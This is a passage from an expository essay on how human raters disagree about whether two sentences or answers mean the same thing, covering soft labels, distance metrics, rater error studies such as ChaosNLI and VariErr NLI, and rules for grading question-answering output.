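| Same practical effect for the user | Would the user do the same thing after reading either answer? | No, if the user was planning to arrive at 4:45. Yes, if the user was planning to arrive at noon. |

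If three raters each use a different criterion, and the one thinking about practical effects imagines a late arrival, the vote is two to one for "different". If this happened often, Dawid and Skene's method would misleadingly treat the rater who looks for the same fact as lenient, even though that rater applied a sensible criterion correctly every time.

The criteria also can't be ranked from strict to lenient. "Acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" are two names for one drug, so for a pharmacist they pass the tests of mutual entailment and same fact. But a patient told to avoid "paracetamol" may not recognise the drug in a packet labelled "acetaminophen", so the two answers could have very different practical effects for that patient.

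### What a stated criterion leaves open

Stating a criterion doesn't remove every borderline case. If the model had answered "around 5 p.m.", raters looking for the same fact would still have to decide whether that is the same closing time. Even after training, Wegmann and colleagues' raters disagreed about the interview exchange about money.

People misapply even rules they think are clear. The clinicians who discussed the radiologists' disagreements concluded that the guideline was clear. The organisers of the 2005 competition accepted the inference from "Hippos do come into conflict with people quite often" to "Hippopotamus attacks human", although, as Zaenen and colleagues point out, a conflict need not be an attack. Longer instructions don't necessarily solve this. Kalouli and colleagues tried to relabel part of SICK using detailed guidelines that drew on concepts such as vagueness and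 whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The attempt failed, and they concluded that no guidelines, however specific, would remove all the disagreement.

Mutual entailment, which sounds like the most exact of the three criteria, also needs a definition. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) compare three ways to define the NLI labels. A pair is neutral if a implies neither b nor its negation. In elementary logic, "a implies b" is false only when a is true and b is false, so no pair could be neutral, because a would have to be true while b was both false and true.

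A stricter definition, written □(a → b), requires b to be true in every relevant possible situation where a is true. This makes room for neutral pairs, but an impossible statement now entails everything and contradicts everything. The third definition adds that a must be possible:

◇a ∧ □(a → b)

If contradiction is defined in the same way, each pair gets exactly one label. But contradiction is then no longer symmetric, because a possible statement contradicts an impossible one but not vice versa.

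The choice of definition can affect how a grader treats answers in mathematics. Korman and colleagues note that under the stricter definition, everything entails a statement that can't be false. If the truths of arithmetic hold in every possible situation, "17 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" entail each other, and the third definition gives the same result. Nobody would want a grader to accept one for the other. Korman and colleagues avoid this by asking what a typical reader would be justified in inferring, but raters can disagree about that too.

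The choice of criterion also depends on who makes it. An examiner testing what a model knows would probably prefer the same-fact criterion, while a hospital would care more about what patients do after reading the answer. Defining "same" precisely does not settle which of them a general benchmark should serve.

Someone who wants the question made precise can accept all this and still reply that a disputed criterion is better than a hidden one, because people can publish it and others can change it. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions about library closing times correctly, and one adds true details to half of its correct answers. Under the same-fact criterion, both score 80. Under mutual entailment, the model that adds details scores only 40. A developer who publishes both results lets readers choose the one that fits their purpose. If the models had ranked in the same order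 under every plausible criterion, readers could compare them without settling the dispute.

Stating the criterion takes extra work, and judging practical effects requires a description of the user, which a question and a reference answer don't provide. But an unstated criterion can change with the wording of the question. Michail and colleagues changed many of a model's verdicts just by asking whether sentences were "semantically equivalent" instead of "paraphrases".

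## The view that the spread of judgments should be kept

More detailed instructions can make raters agree without making their labels better. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe a project whose guidelines required raters to treat geographic relations as fixed. Raters therefore had to label a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital, though on one clear reading she is somewhere else. A rule like this raises the agreement score and hides differences in how people read the sentence.

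Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers to read medical sentences and pick the relation between two highlighted terms. Everyone chose "treats" for "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus". Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence about people using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. That sentence only hints that antibiotics work against typhus, but a majority vote could easily give both sentences the same label. Aroyo and Welty would give the unclear one less weight in training and testing. When each worker picks one label, their clarity score is the largest vote count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. It is 1 for a unanimous vote. For the interview exchange about money, which nine of 20 raters called a paraphrase, it would be

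11 / √(9² + 11²) ≈ 0.77

With only two labels, the score can't fall below 0.71.

That exchange would get the same gold label, "not a paraphrase", if all 20 raters had chosen it. People who want to keep the spread argue that a split that would recur among other careful readers is a fact about the text and its readers, which a majority vote discards. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that some splits do recur in NLI.

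Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, use this argument against Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, who would test programs only on items that raters agree about. They reply that dropping the disputed items may raise scores but hides what the task is really like. They note that machine translation evaluators already accept several correct translations of one sentence. The analogy is imperfect because two different translations can both be right, while "same" and "different" can't both be right under one criterion. But raters often have different criteria in mind. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views can't all hold.

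The view now has many supporters. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025, call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. Aroyo and Welty go further by claiming that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Evaluators can keep the votes without accepting that claim, because it is true either way that nine of those 20 raters said yes.

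### Soft labels, individual raters and response sets

The proposal takes three forms, which differ in what researchers collect and ask a model to predict.

The simplest method is to predict the soft label. This needs no record of who voted, so it suits anonymous crowds in which different people rate different items. Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025) apply it to sentence similarity, where raters give scores from 0 to 5 and most systems reduce those scores to an average. One of their two models predicts a bell curve over the scores. A bell curve has a single peak, so it would be a poor fit for the alien pair, which got two low scores and two high ones. Their other model predicts soft labels more directly and did better, especially on the most ambiguous pairs.

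A model can instead predict each rater's own label, which Leonardelli and colleagues call the perspectivist approach. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* uses the term more broadly, for methods that model different human perspectives. Suppose one system predicts -2 for the two raters who gave the alien pair low scores and 4 for the two who gave it high scores, and a second system swaps these predictions. Both systems predict the same soft label, half on -2 and half on 4, but the first is off by an average of 0.75 points per rater and the second by 6.25.

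Adding up predictions for individual raters gives a soft label, but a soft label doesn't show which rater gave which answer. To predict individual raters' answers, however, a system needs earlier labels or other information from each rater. Every rater in the test data for the 2025 competition had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues could not test whether the systems would work for new raters.

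Neither approach shows whether one person would accept both answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, therefore ask each rater for a response set, meaning all the labels that the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be "yes", "no" or both. Let y be the share of raters who accept only "yes" and b the share who accept both. If f is the probability that someone who accepts both says "yes" when forced to choose, then

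share who say "yes" = y + f × b

For the interview exchange, this share is 0.45. That could mean 45% of raters accept only "yes" and 55% accept only "no". It could also mean 20% accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no", and the other half accept both and choose between them with equal probability, since 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.45.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, no number of single-choice votes is enough to tell such cases apart unless the task's instructions specify what to do when several labels seem right, for example by adding a "maybe" option for exactly those cases. Most existing datasets therefore lack this information, however many raters they have. But response sets let a lazy rater avoid every hard choice by accepting every label.

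Researchers can combine these approaches. In an NLI dataset from the 2025 competition, each rater had an identifier and could give an item more than one label, so researchers can see both who disagreed and who accepted several answers.

### Scoring a predicted spread

A predicted spread can be partly right, so researchers score it by its distance from the raters' spread. For plain categories, the competition used the Manhattan distance. If pₖ is the predicted share for label k and qₖ is the actual share, it is

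Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

For the legend pair, 57% of raters chose entailment, 42% neutral and 1% contradiction. A prediction of 60%, 40% and 0% is off by 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06. A prediction of 100% entailment is off by 0.43 + 0.42 + 0.01 = 0.86. The most a prediction can be off by, for any pair, is 2.

The Manhattan distance ignores the order of the labels. If every rater gives a pair 5, the distance is 2 whether the prediction was that they would all give 4 or that they would all give -5. For ordered scales the competition therefore used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If the predicted shares are pictured as piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to rearrange them into the actual shares. The work of moving a pile is its size times the number of points it moves.

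Suppose a system puts all its probability on 1 for the alien pair, close to the raters' mean of 1.25. A quarter has to move to each of the actual scores, -3, -1, 4 and 5:

0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25

If the system puts half on -2 and half on 4, a quarter moves from -2 to -3, another from -2 to -1, and another from 4 to 5. The remaining quarter is already in place:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75

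A system that knows nothing about the pair could also give each of the eleven scores the same probability.

| Prediction for the alien pair | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Half on -2, half on 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Equal shares on all eleven scores | 1.27 | 1.34 |

By Manhattan distance, the know-nothing prediction is the best of the three. By Wasserstein distance, the best is the one that comes close to both groups of raters, which is surely the right result. The know-nothing prediction still easily beats certainty about 1. Certainty about any other single score would also give a distance of at least 3.25, so on a pair this divided it is better to admit ignorance than to predict the average. Leonardelli and colleagues note as a limitation that the largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, so a distance of 1 on this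 eleven-point scale is not comparable with a distance of 1 on a six-point scale.

Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the predicted share over the labels that raters gave. The organisers dropped it in 2025 because Rizzi and colleagues had shown that it has counterintuitive properties. Lower scores are better, but a perfect prediction for the interview exchange scores 0.69, while a poor prediction that gives a share of only 0.6 to a label every rater chose scores 0.51. Cross-entropy also becomes infinite when a system gives no probability to a label that even one rater chose. The first two predictions in the table both get infinite scores for this reason, although one is much better than the other.

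Cross-entropy has an advantage over Manhattan distance when panels are small. Suppose 60% of readers would call each of many pairs "same", but the dataset has only one rater per pair. A system that always predicts 0.6 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.96, while one that always predicts "same" with certainty gets 0.80. Lower is better, so the overconfident system scores better than the one that predicts the shares exactly. Cross-entropy would favour the accurate system. The problem shrinks as panels grow, but a panel of four raters is still small.

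### Careless raters

A dataset that keeps every vote also keeps the careless ones. If a fifth of raters click at random on a yes-or-no question, about a tenth of the votes will be wrong even when everyone else agrees, and those votes will look like a minority opinion. This objection applies to Basile and colleagues, who list lapses of attention among the causes of disagreement but reject the idea of removing noise. Plank, who also worked on that paper, later distinguished variation from error more clearly, requiring variation to be plausible and counting slips of attention as errors. Plank accepts that separating the two is an unsolved problem.

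Aroyo and Welty do try to remove careless workers. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for being given unclear ones. They then look for workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker either. They report that these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. This is fairer than comparing each rater only with the majority, as He and colleagues did, because an unusually strict worker won't be flagged if a few others are equally strict. But a panel of four may include only one such worker.

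The test can also miss mistakes that several people make. *From Disagreement to Understanding* gives an example in which one sentence says that sunlight turns auburn hair to gold. A second sentence uses many of the same words but has the hair turn gold before the sun hits it. Raters who skim may choose entailment because of the shared words, and if several of them do, the test won't catch the mistake. The paper treats this as a probable error, even though it argues for keeping real differences of interpretation. It adds that there is no established way to separate disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by the instructions or the raters. A soft label alone can't separate them, since it doesn't show why anyone chose a label.

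### Whose judgments the spread describes

A soft label also depends on who the raters are. Aroyo and Welty found that the overall spread of labels looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments, 15 was the lowest number that gave a stable result. But a result that is stable for one group of people can be wrong for another. For example, one sentence said that a doctor had identified a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled haemophilia as the cause because they knew that it was, while laypeople read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. Recruiting more laypeople would probably have made little difference.

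Supporters can fairly reply that a gold label depends on its raters just as much, and that users are less likely to notice. Plank urges dataset builders to publish each rater's labels, along with background information about the raters where they can do so responsibly. If doctors were among the raters, a hospital could then look only at their labels. But four raters can't represent everyone who uses Quora, even if their ages and nationalities are published.

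### Deciding late

Quora still has to either merge the two questions about aliens or show both. Supporters of keeping the spread of judgments can reply that whoever makes this decision should make it as late as possible, once they know what it is for.

Suppose s is the share of raters who consider two questions the same, and treat it as the probability that a user will agree with them. Merging the questions costs m for a user who sees a difference. Leaving them separate costs d for a user who doesn't. Merging is better on average when s × d is greater than (1 − s) × m, or

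s > m / (m + d)

If a wrong merger is four times as bad as a duplicate, the threshold is 0.8. If positive scores count as "same", s is 0.5 for the alien pair, so the questions stay separate. Someone collecting stories about extraterrestrials might find a duplicate three times as bad as a wrong merger. Their threshold would be 0.25, so they would merge the questions. Both people can use the same soft label, but a gold label would be wrong for one of them.

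Guerdan and colleagues make a similar argument for response sets. A website may want to remove any comment that is toxic on one reasonable reading, even if raters who had to choose would usually call it harmless. If the dataset records only forced choices, it shows how the raters settled such cases, and the website can't recover the other readings they thought reasonable.

A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results could pick the one that makes its own model look best, so benchmark designers should set the threshold in advance. A threshold also can't provide information that raters were never asked for. If they judged only whether "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" name the same drug, a hospital couldn't learn from their votes whether its patients know both names, whatever threshold it used.

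## How much of the disagreement is error

Whether a dataset should keep an outvoted rater's label depends largely on whether that rater made a mistake. One way to find out is to ask more people. If the disagreement came from carelessness, most of the new raters should agree on one label, but if people really do read the answers differently, the new raters should split in much the same way as the original ones.

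### Splits that recur among new raters

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski ran this test in 2019 on 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets, showing each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true, from -50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose ratings bore little relation to other people's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs, with a mean of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle.

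For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, in which ratings scatter around one best answer. The other was a mixture, which could add more bell curves if the ratings seemed to form separate groups. They then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the ten unseen ratings. A mixture can treat a few stray ratings as a group, but this won't help it predict new ratings unless the group is real.

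For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second group that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the mixture and the single curve differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better. For one pair with two clear groups, the rating depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. For most pairs, though, a single curve did just as well, and forcing the model to use more than one often made its predictions worse.

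The ratings for most pairs have one peak, as expected if each pair has a correct answer and raters sometimes miss it. Random error is a poor explanation for the pairs whose raters split into two groups, but shared error is still possible. If a quarter of all readers misread a sentence in the same way, two or three of the next ten raters will probably misread it too, so a split can recur even when one side is wrong.

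Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagree because short sentences leave out context, and found that ratings varied more when raters saw more context. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed one word in each, such as "boating" to "picnicking". Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the changed sentence with the whole original paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Among those who saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought that the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group still thought it possible.

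Longer texts are also more tiring to rate, so some of the extra variance may come from inattention. But tired raters should scatter at random rather than form groups, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how much better the mixture predicted unseen ratings than the single curve did. The mixture's advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but only to 0.22 for paragraphs. The rise in variance between sentences and paragraphs could therefore be mostly fatigue. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, but it doesn't support the idea that context alone would bring raters together. It doesn't test whether a stated purpose would, because nobody told the raters what their judgments were for.

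### A hundred raters per pair

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels collected for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The pairs came from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar collection that covers more kinds of writing.

Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use it to find careless raters. They tested raters on pairs where more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had chosen the same label. New raters had to get five of these right, then at least 75% of another ten or so. After that, about one in ten of the pairs they labelled was a hidden check. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the average accuracy of those who kept working levelled off at around 92%.

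Even a pair with an obvious answer should therefore get about eight mistaken votes in 100. That is far too few to explain an even split, such as the one over a text about a person "gliding with a huge parachute" as the sun rises. Of 100 raters, 50 said it follows that the person is "falling to safety", and 50 said that this might or might not be true.

Five earlier raters had split three to two on the parachute pair, and also on whether a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, with three saying that she is. Of the 100 new raters, 93 said that one can't tell whether she is, but the new raters split exactly evenly on the parachute pair. The first five votes didn't show which disagreement more raters would settle.

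The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. But Nie and colleagues had picked pairs on which only three of five earlier raters agreed. If no other labels in the two source sets would have changed, the rates for the full sets would be about 4% and 5%. They also relabelled a third set, in which raters choose the more likely of two explanations for an event, and did not select its items for disagreement. Those items tended to produce either strong agreement or strong disagreement, with fewer in between.

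Under the instructions, unsure raters had to choose the best category anyway. The even split over the parachute could therefore come from two groups with firm opposing views, or from 100 people who could each have chosen either category. Guerdan and colleagues raise this problem about forced choices.

### Reasons for the splits

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* sorts 450 of the ChaosNLI pairs by what probably divided the raters. It uses ten causes, grouped into three classes, and a pair can have more than one cause. About 68% of the assigned causes come from the meaning of the sentences. Another 20% come from gaps in the instructions, mostly about whether two sentences concern the same person or event, and 12% come from the raters' habits.

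Only one of the ten causes, accepting a second sentence because it repeats the first one's words, looks like plain error. This may have happened with the sentences about sunlight and auburn hair. It makes up less than 2% of the causes the paper's two linguists recorded, but error may account for more of the disagreement than that. The linguists looked for features of each pair that could divide careful readers, and a trained linguist can find one in almost any sentence. They found at least one in all but 11 of the first 400 pairs, and they couldn't ask the raters to explain their labels.

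Raters' habit of letting minor additions pass can also make them agree on a label that is arguably wrong. One text says that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty. A second sentence repeats this and adds "said the report", although the text mentions no report. Ninety-seven of 100 raters said that the second sentence follows from the text. When a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment added "all year round", only seven said that it followed. The mention of a report is easier to overlook or forgive because it isn't the point of the sentence. An estimate of error based only on split votes will miss cases like this.

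The most common cause is that the second sentence is likely but not certain. In one story, somebody says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Sixty-three raters said it follows that Sir James thinks it absurd, 35 said it might or might not be so, and two said it was false. The paper suggests that they may all have thought it about equally likely, say 60%. If so, they disagreed only about how likely something must be before it "follows".

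The paper contrasts this with a pair in which raters may have had different readings. The first sentence says that certain people can't restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued, and the second says that they can't restrict the timing. The second certainly follows from the first if it is about the time after issue, but it may not if it is about the time before. The share of "follows" votes depends on how many raters had each reading, and it need not match any one rater's confidence.

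A slider could help tell these cases apart. If people share a belief of 60%, their ratings should form one peak slightly above the middle, while two readings of the question should produce two peaks. This may partly explain why Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a sizeable second group on only a fifth of their pairs. People who want the question made precise could try to fix the Sir James case by setting a threshold for "likely" and the product release case by specifying a date.

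### Asking raters to check their own labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) let raters decide which of their own labels were errors. Four raters labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They could give a pair several labels, but had to write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, all four read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without the writers' names, and said whether each made sense. The paper counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own reason.

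The 500 pairs had 878 labels in total, where each distinct label counts once per pair no matter how many raters chose it. Of these, 129 (14.7%) were errors.

One rater's judgment was an obvious slip. A text says that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity "despite the Jesuit presence in Asia". The rater said this implies that the Jesuits helped to convert the inhabitants, because both sentences suggest "that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the reason was probably meant for another pair. All four raters, including the one who wrote the reason, later rejected it.

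Other errors are less clear. Another text says a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second sentence says preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later took it back, so the label counts as an error. Yet two of the other three raters thought the rater's reason for the label made sense.

The drop in labels after the check gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement was error. The average pair had 1.76 labels before the check and 1.50 after it. One label per pair would mean no disagreement, so the excess fell from 0.76 to 0.50, or by about a third. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping only labels with a reason that at least two of the other three raters accepted. That left 1.28 labels per pair and cut the original excess by more than 60%, but it also removes good readings that only one rater can see.

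Self-checking can miss errors, because someone who misunderstands a sentence may misunderstand it again a month later. It can also count too many, because someone may drop a defensible label after reading three opposing reasons. The 14.7% figure comes from pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so it would probably be lower for ordinary NLI data.

Many unpopular labels were not errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 raters had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, more than twice the overall rate. But deleting all 100 would also have removed 65 labels that someone still stood by after a second look.

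Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgments to find out what makes a rater accept a reason. Their model adds up four influences:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + judge + pair + writer + match between writer and judge

In the model, about half of the variance from these influences comes from who is judging, 40% from the pair, 10% from the match between writer and judge, and 1% from the writer. If people disagreed only because some pairs are harder than others, the pair should account for nearly all of this variance. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several individual standards better than one shared truth.

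The model supports this conclusion only weakly. A lenient judge and a strict one can understand two sentences in the same way, and the estimate for judges is based on four people. Chew and colleagues also note that two raters may match because they share a bad habit, such as relying on repeated words. A more telling finding is that raters' labels differed from the consensus far more often on ambiguous pairs, but raters were less likely to take back their labels on those pairs. The higher rate of differing labels is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous pairs. The lower rate of retraction suggests that a majority vote would often count a label as an error when the rater still believes it is right.

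Agreement on a label can also hide differences in reasoning. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe) collected 1,415 explanations for labels on 122 MNLI pairs and found that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that two raters' explanations are more reliably alike when they use the same kind of reasoning than when the raters only choose the same label.

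### Whether difficult logic is to blame

Raters might make more mistakes when a sentence contains a word like "not", "every" or "most". "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark". A rater who only checks whether the second sentence describes the same thing in more general words will wrongly conclude that "No dogs bark" entails "No animals bark".

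Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find such words in ChaosNLI. Raters disagreed slightly more about sentences that contained them, but this logical structure explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in disagreement. Choi also found that, among the VariErr NLI pairs that had received more than one label, 40% of those with such words in the second sentence included an error, compared with 33% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

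The program works from a fixed list of words and sometimes misreads them, for example by taking "little" in "little children" to mean "hardly any". ChaosNLI also contains few pairs on which everyone agrees, which makes any cause of disagreement harder to detect. The true share could therefore be larger than 5%, but logical structure is unlikely to be the main cause. A clearer rule about negation would probably settle few of these disputes.

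### Paraphrases

Those results concern inference in one direction. For paraphrase, the fullest evidence comes from ContextDeP, Wegmann and colleagues' collection of news interview exchanges. It has 5,581 judgments on 600 exchanges, with up to 21 raters per exchange. Raters had to pass a training before they could contribute labels, and only 49% of those who finished it passed.

Agreement was still low in all three sets. Alpha was 0.32 for the 100 exchanges of which about half were likely paraphrases, 0.23 for 100 random exchanges, and 0.19 for 400 exchanges that the researchers expected to be mostly paraphrases. The gap between the first two figures probably comes from how alpha works, since raters matched the majority about equally often in both sets (71% and 72%). Only 13 of the random exchanges had a majority for "paraphrase", and lopsided labels lower alpha, as in the example of the ten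 imaginary pairs. Raters did agree less on the 400 exchanges, where they matched the majority only 65% of the time.

Wegmann and colleagues checked 100 judgments from the random set and found 90% of them at least plausible. Raters in that set went against the majority 28% of the time. Even if the other ten judgments were all wrong verdicts, error would explain only a little over a third of the minority votes. That share is close to the estimate from VariErr NLI. But the sample is small, and researchers who expect reasonable disagreement may be too quick to call a judgment plausible.

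Some evidence also suggests that the raters read carefully. Anyone who called a reply a paraphrase had to mark the matching words in both speakers' turns. When at least two raters marked the same reply, they agreed more about which words matched (alpha between 0.42 and 0.53) than raters overall agreed about whether a reply was a paraphrase.

The instructions excluded replies that add a new conclusion, but raters still had to decide what the host in the exchange about money meant by "It can't hurt". In another exchange, a guest says that something would have to be set up in a flight plan. The host replies that the pilot would have to enter a drop to 5,000 feet and a climb back to 35,000. Eight of 15 raters called this a paraphrase, but the others could reasonably disagree because the host added figures.

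The 338 pairs of very similar sentences in PARAPHRASUS, the benchmark by Michail and colleagues, seem to give more support to the view that each pair has one correct label. The semantics expert and the student who labeled them reached a kappa of 0.63 before discussion, which then settled 77% of their disagreements. Many of these may have been oversights that one of them corrected once the other pointed them out. But a student may defer to an expert without being convinced. The two also agreed that some pairs were not paraphrases, although earlier raters had given those pairs the highest similarity score, which was supposed to mean complete equivalence.

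More disagreement disappears when raters have more influence over one another. About a third of disagreements disappeared when raters reviewed their own labels, over 60% when other raters could reject a label, and 77% when two people talked. The tasks and measures differ, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, some of the apparent error correction may be people adopting each other's standards.

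### Agreement by task

| Task | Pairs | Raters per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, all labels (Weber-Genzel and colleagues) | 500 that had divided earlier raters | 4 | alpha 0.35 |
| NLI, only labels whose authors still accept them | the same 500 | 4 | alpha 0.50 |
| NLI, only labels that other raters accept | the same 500 | 4 | alpha 0.69 |
| Paraphrase in interviews (Wegmann and colleagues) | 100, about half likely paraphrases | 20 on average | alpha 0.32 |
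| Paraphrase in interviews | 100 at random | 6 on average | alpha 0.23 |
| Paraphrase in interviews | 400, mostly likely paraphrases | 7 or 8 on average | alpha 0.19 |
| Paraphrase of single sentences (Michail and colleagues) | 338 very similar | 2 | kappa 0.63 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, partly because the NLI figures include partial credit when two raters' sets of labels overlap. None of the rows involves marking a factual answer against a reference answer. Agreement on that task can be higher, as it was for SciEGQA.

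The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is the best evidence in the table that some labels are wrong, because it comes from raters withdrawing their own labels. But the remaining disagreement weakens the claim that every pair has one correct label. At an alpha of 0.50, raters still disagree half as much as they would by chance, even after they have rechecked their own labels. The rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence of error, because removing labels that other people reject is almost certain to raise agreement.

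The interview figures suggest that a definition may not be enough to make raters agree, because these raters had one and had passed a test on it. But the definition asked for "approximate" equivalence without saying how close that had to be, so a more precise one might have helped. Nobody told the raters in the table how their judgments would be used, so these figures don't show how much a stated purpose would help.

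People who want to keep the spread of labels can point to the disagreement that remains at 0.50 and to the groups that reappeared in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's unseen ratings. Their case for keeping labels that raters later withdrew is weaker. If a dataset kept every vote without a second round, its users could not know that the one vote that the Jesuits had helped was a slip.

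## Effect on marking answers as right or wrong

A question usually narrows what "the same" means, so raters should find it easier to mark a factual answer than to compare two sentences with no stated purpose. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" mean different things, but either is an acceptable answer to the question of which teachers are retiring the most. The example comes from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), the founding study of this kind of marking, which appeared when most graders compared only the words.

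### Matching words

Exact match, the simplest grader, accepts an answer only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, usually after a program has removed punctuation and words such as "the". If the question is whether Tesla graduated and the reference answer is "no", exact match marks "He never graduated from the university" wrong.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the answer:

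F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. Suppose someone asks what is typical of the weather in southern California apart from sunshine. The reference answer is "infrequent rain" and a model answers "rain". Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67, although the answer is almost the opposite of the right one. A predicted sea level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same range.

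A partial F1 score also doesn't mean that an answer is partly right. Bulian and colleagues found that people accepted a sizeable share of answers at every F1 score above 0, so an answer that scores 0.6 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 0.3.

### Four questions for raters

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers whose wording differed from the reference answer. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the model's answer, and then answered up to four questions about the model's answer:

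1. Is it completely different from the reference answer?
2. Could it replace the reference answer without losing anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it leave out something important?
4. Does it add something misleading, or far too much that is superfluous?

The rating ended when the rater answered "yes" to the first or second question. An answer counted as equivalent if the rater said "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

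This definition is deliberately asymmetric. The model's answer must contain at least as much relevant information as the reference answer and no more irrelevant information. For example, if the question is when a library closes, "At 5 p.m., but last entry is at 4:30" can replace "At 5 p.m.", because a visitor would probably want to know about last entry. The shorter answer can't replace the longer one because it leaves out that information.

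Raters judged 55% of the answers equivalent, so exact match would have been wrong about more than half of the answers it rejected. The raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.84, compared with 0.32 for the most evenly mixed set of interview exchanges. When an answer had several ratings, they were unanimous over 88% of the time. The question and passage probably helped raters agree by showing what the answer was for.

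The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered too. In early rounds, the raters judged only whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and they were often confused about the details. Bulian and colleagues had more success after they put the exact criterion into the question. They also avoided the word "equivalence" because people might interpret it in different ways. This supports the view that the question must be made precise first, though Bulian and colleagues don't report how much agreement improved.

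The definition still leaves raters to decide what is relevant, such as whether the month matters when a model answers "1945" instead of "September 1945".

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, Bulian and colleagues used theirs to train a grader called BEM. It is based on BERT, an early language model, and predicts whether people would accept an answer. They suggest that judging an answer is easier than answering the question, because the grader has a correct answer to compare with.

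### Rules from quiz competitions

Quiz organisers have had to settle disputed answers for decades, often with an annoyed contestant in front of them. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, adapted rules from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs competitions for schools and adults, and from the television show *Jeopardy!*

The seven rules allow well-known aliases, for example, but require exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. An answer may give less detail if it keeps the essentials, or more detail if nothing in it conflicts with the reference answer. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference answer is "France", "Europe" is wrong.

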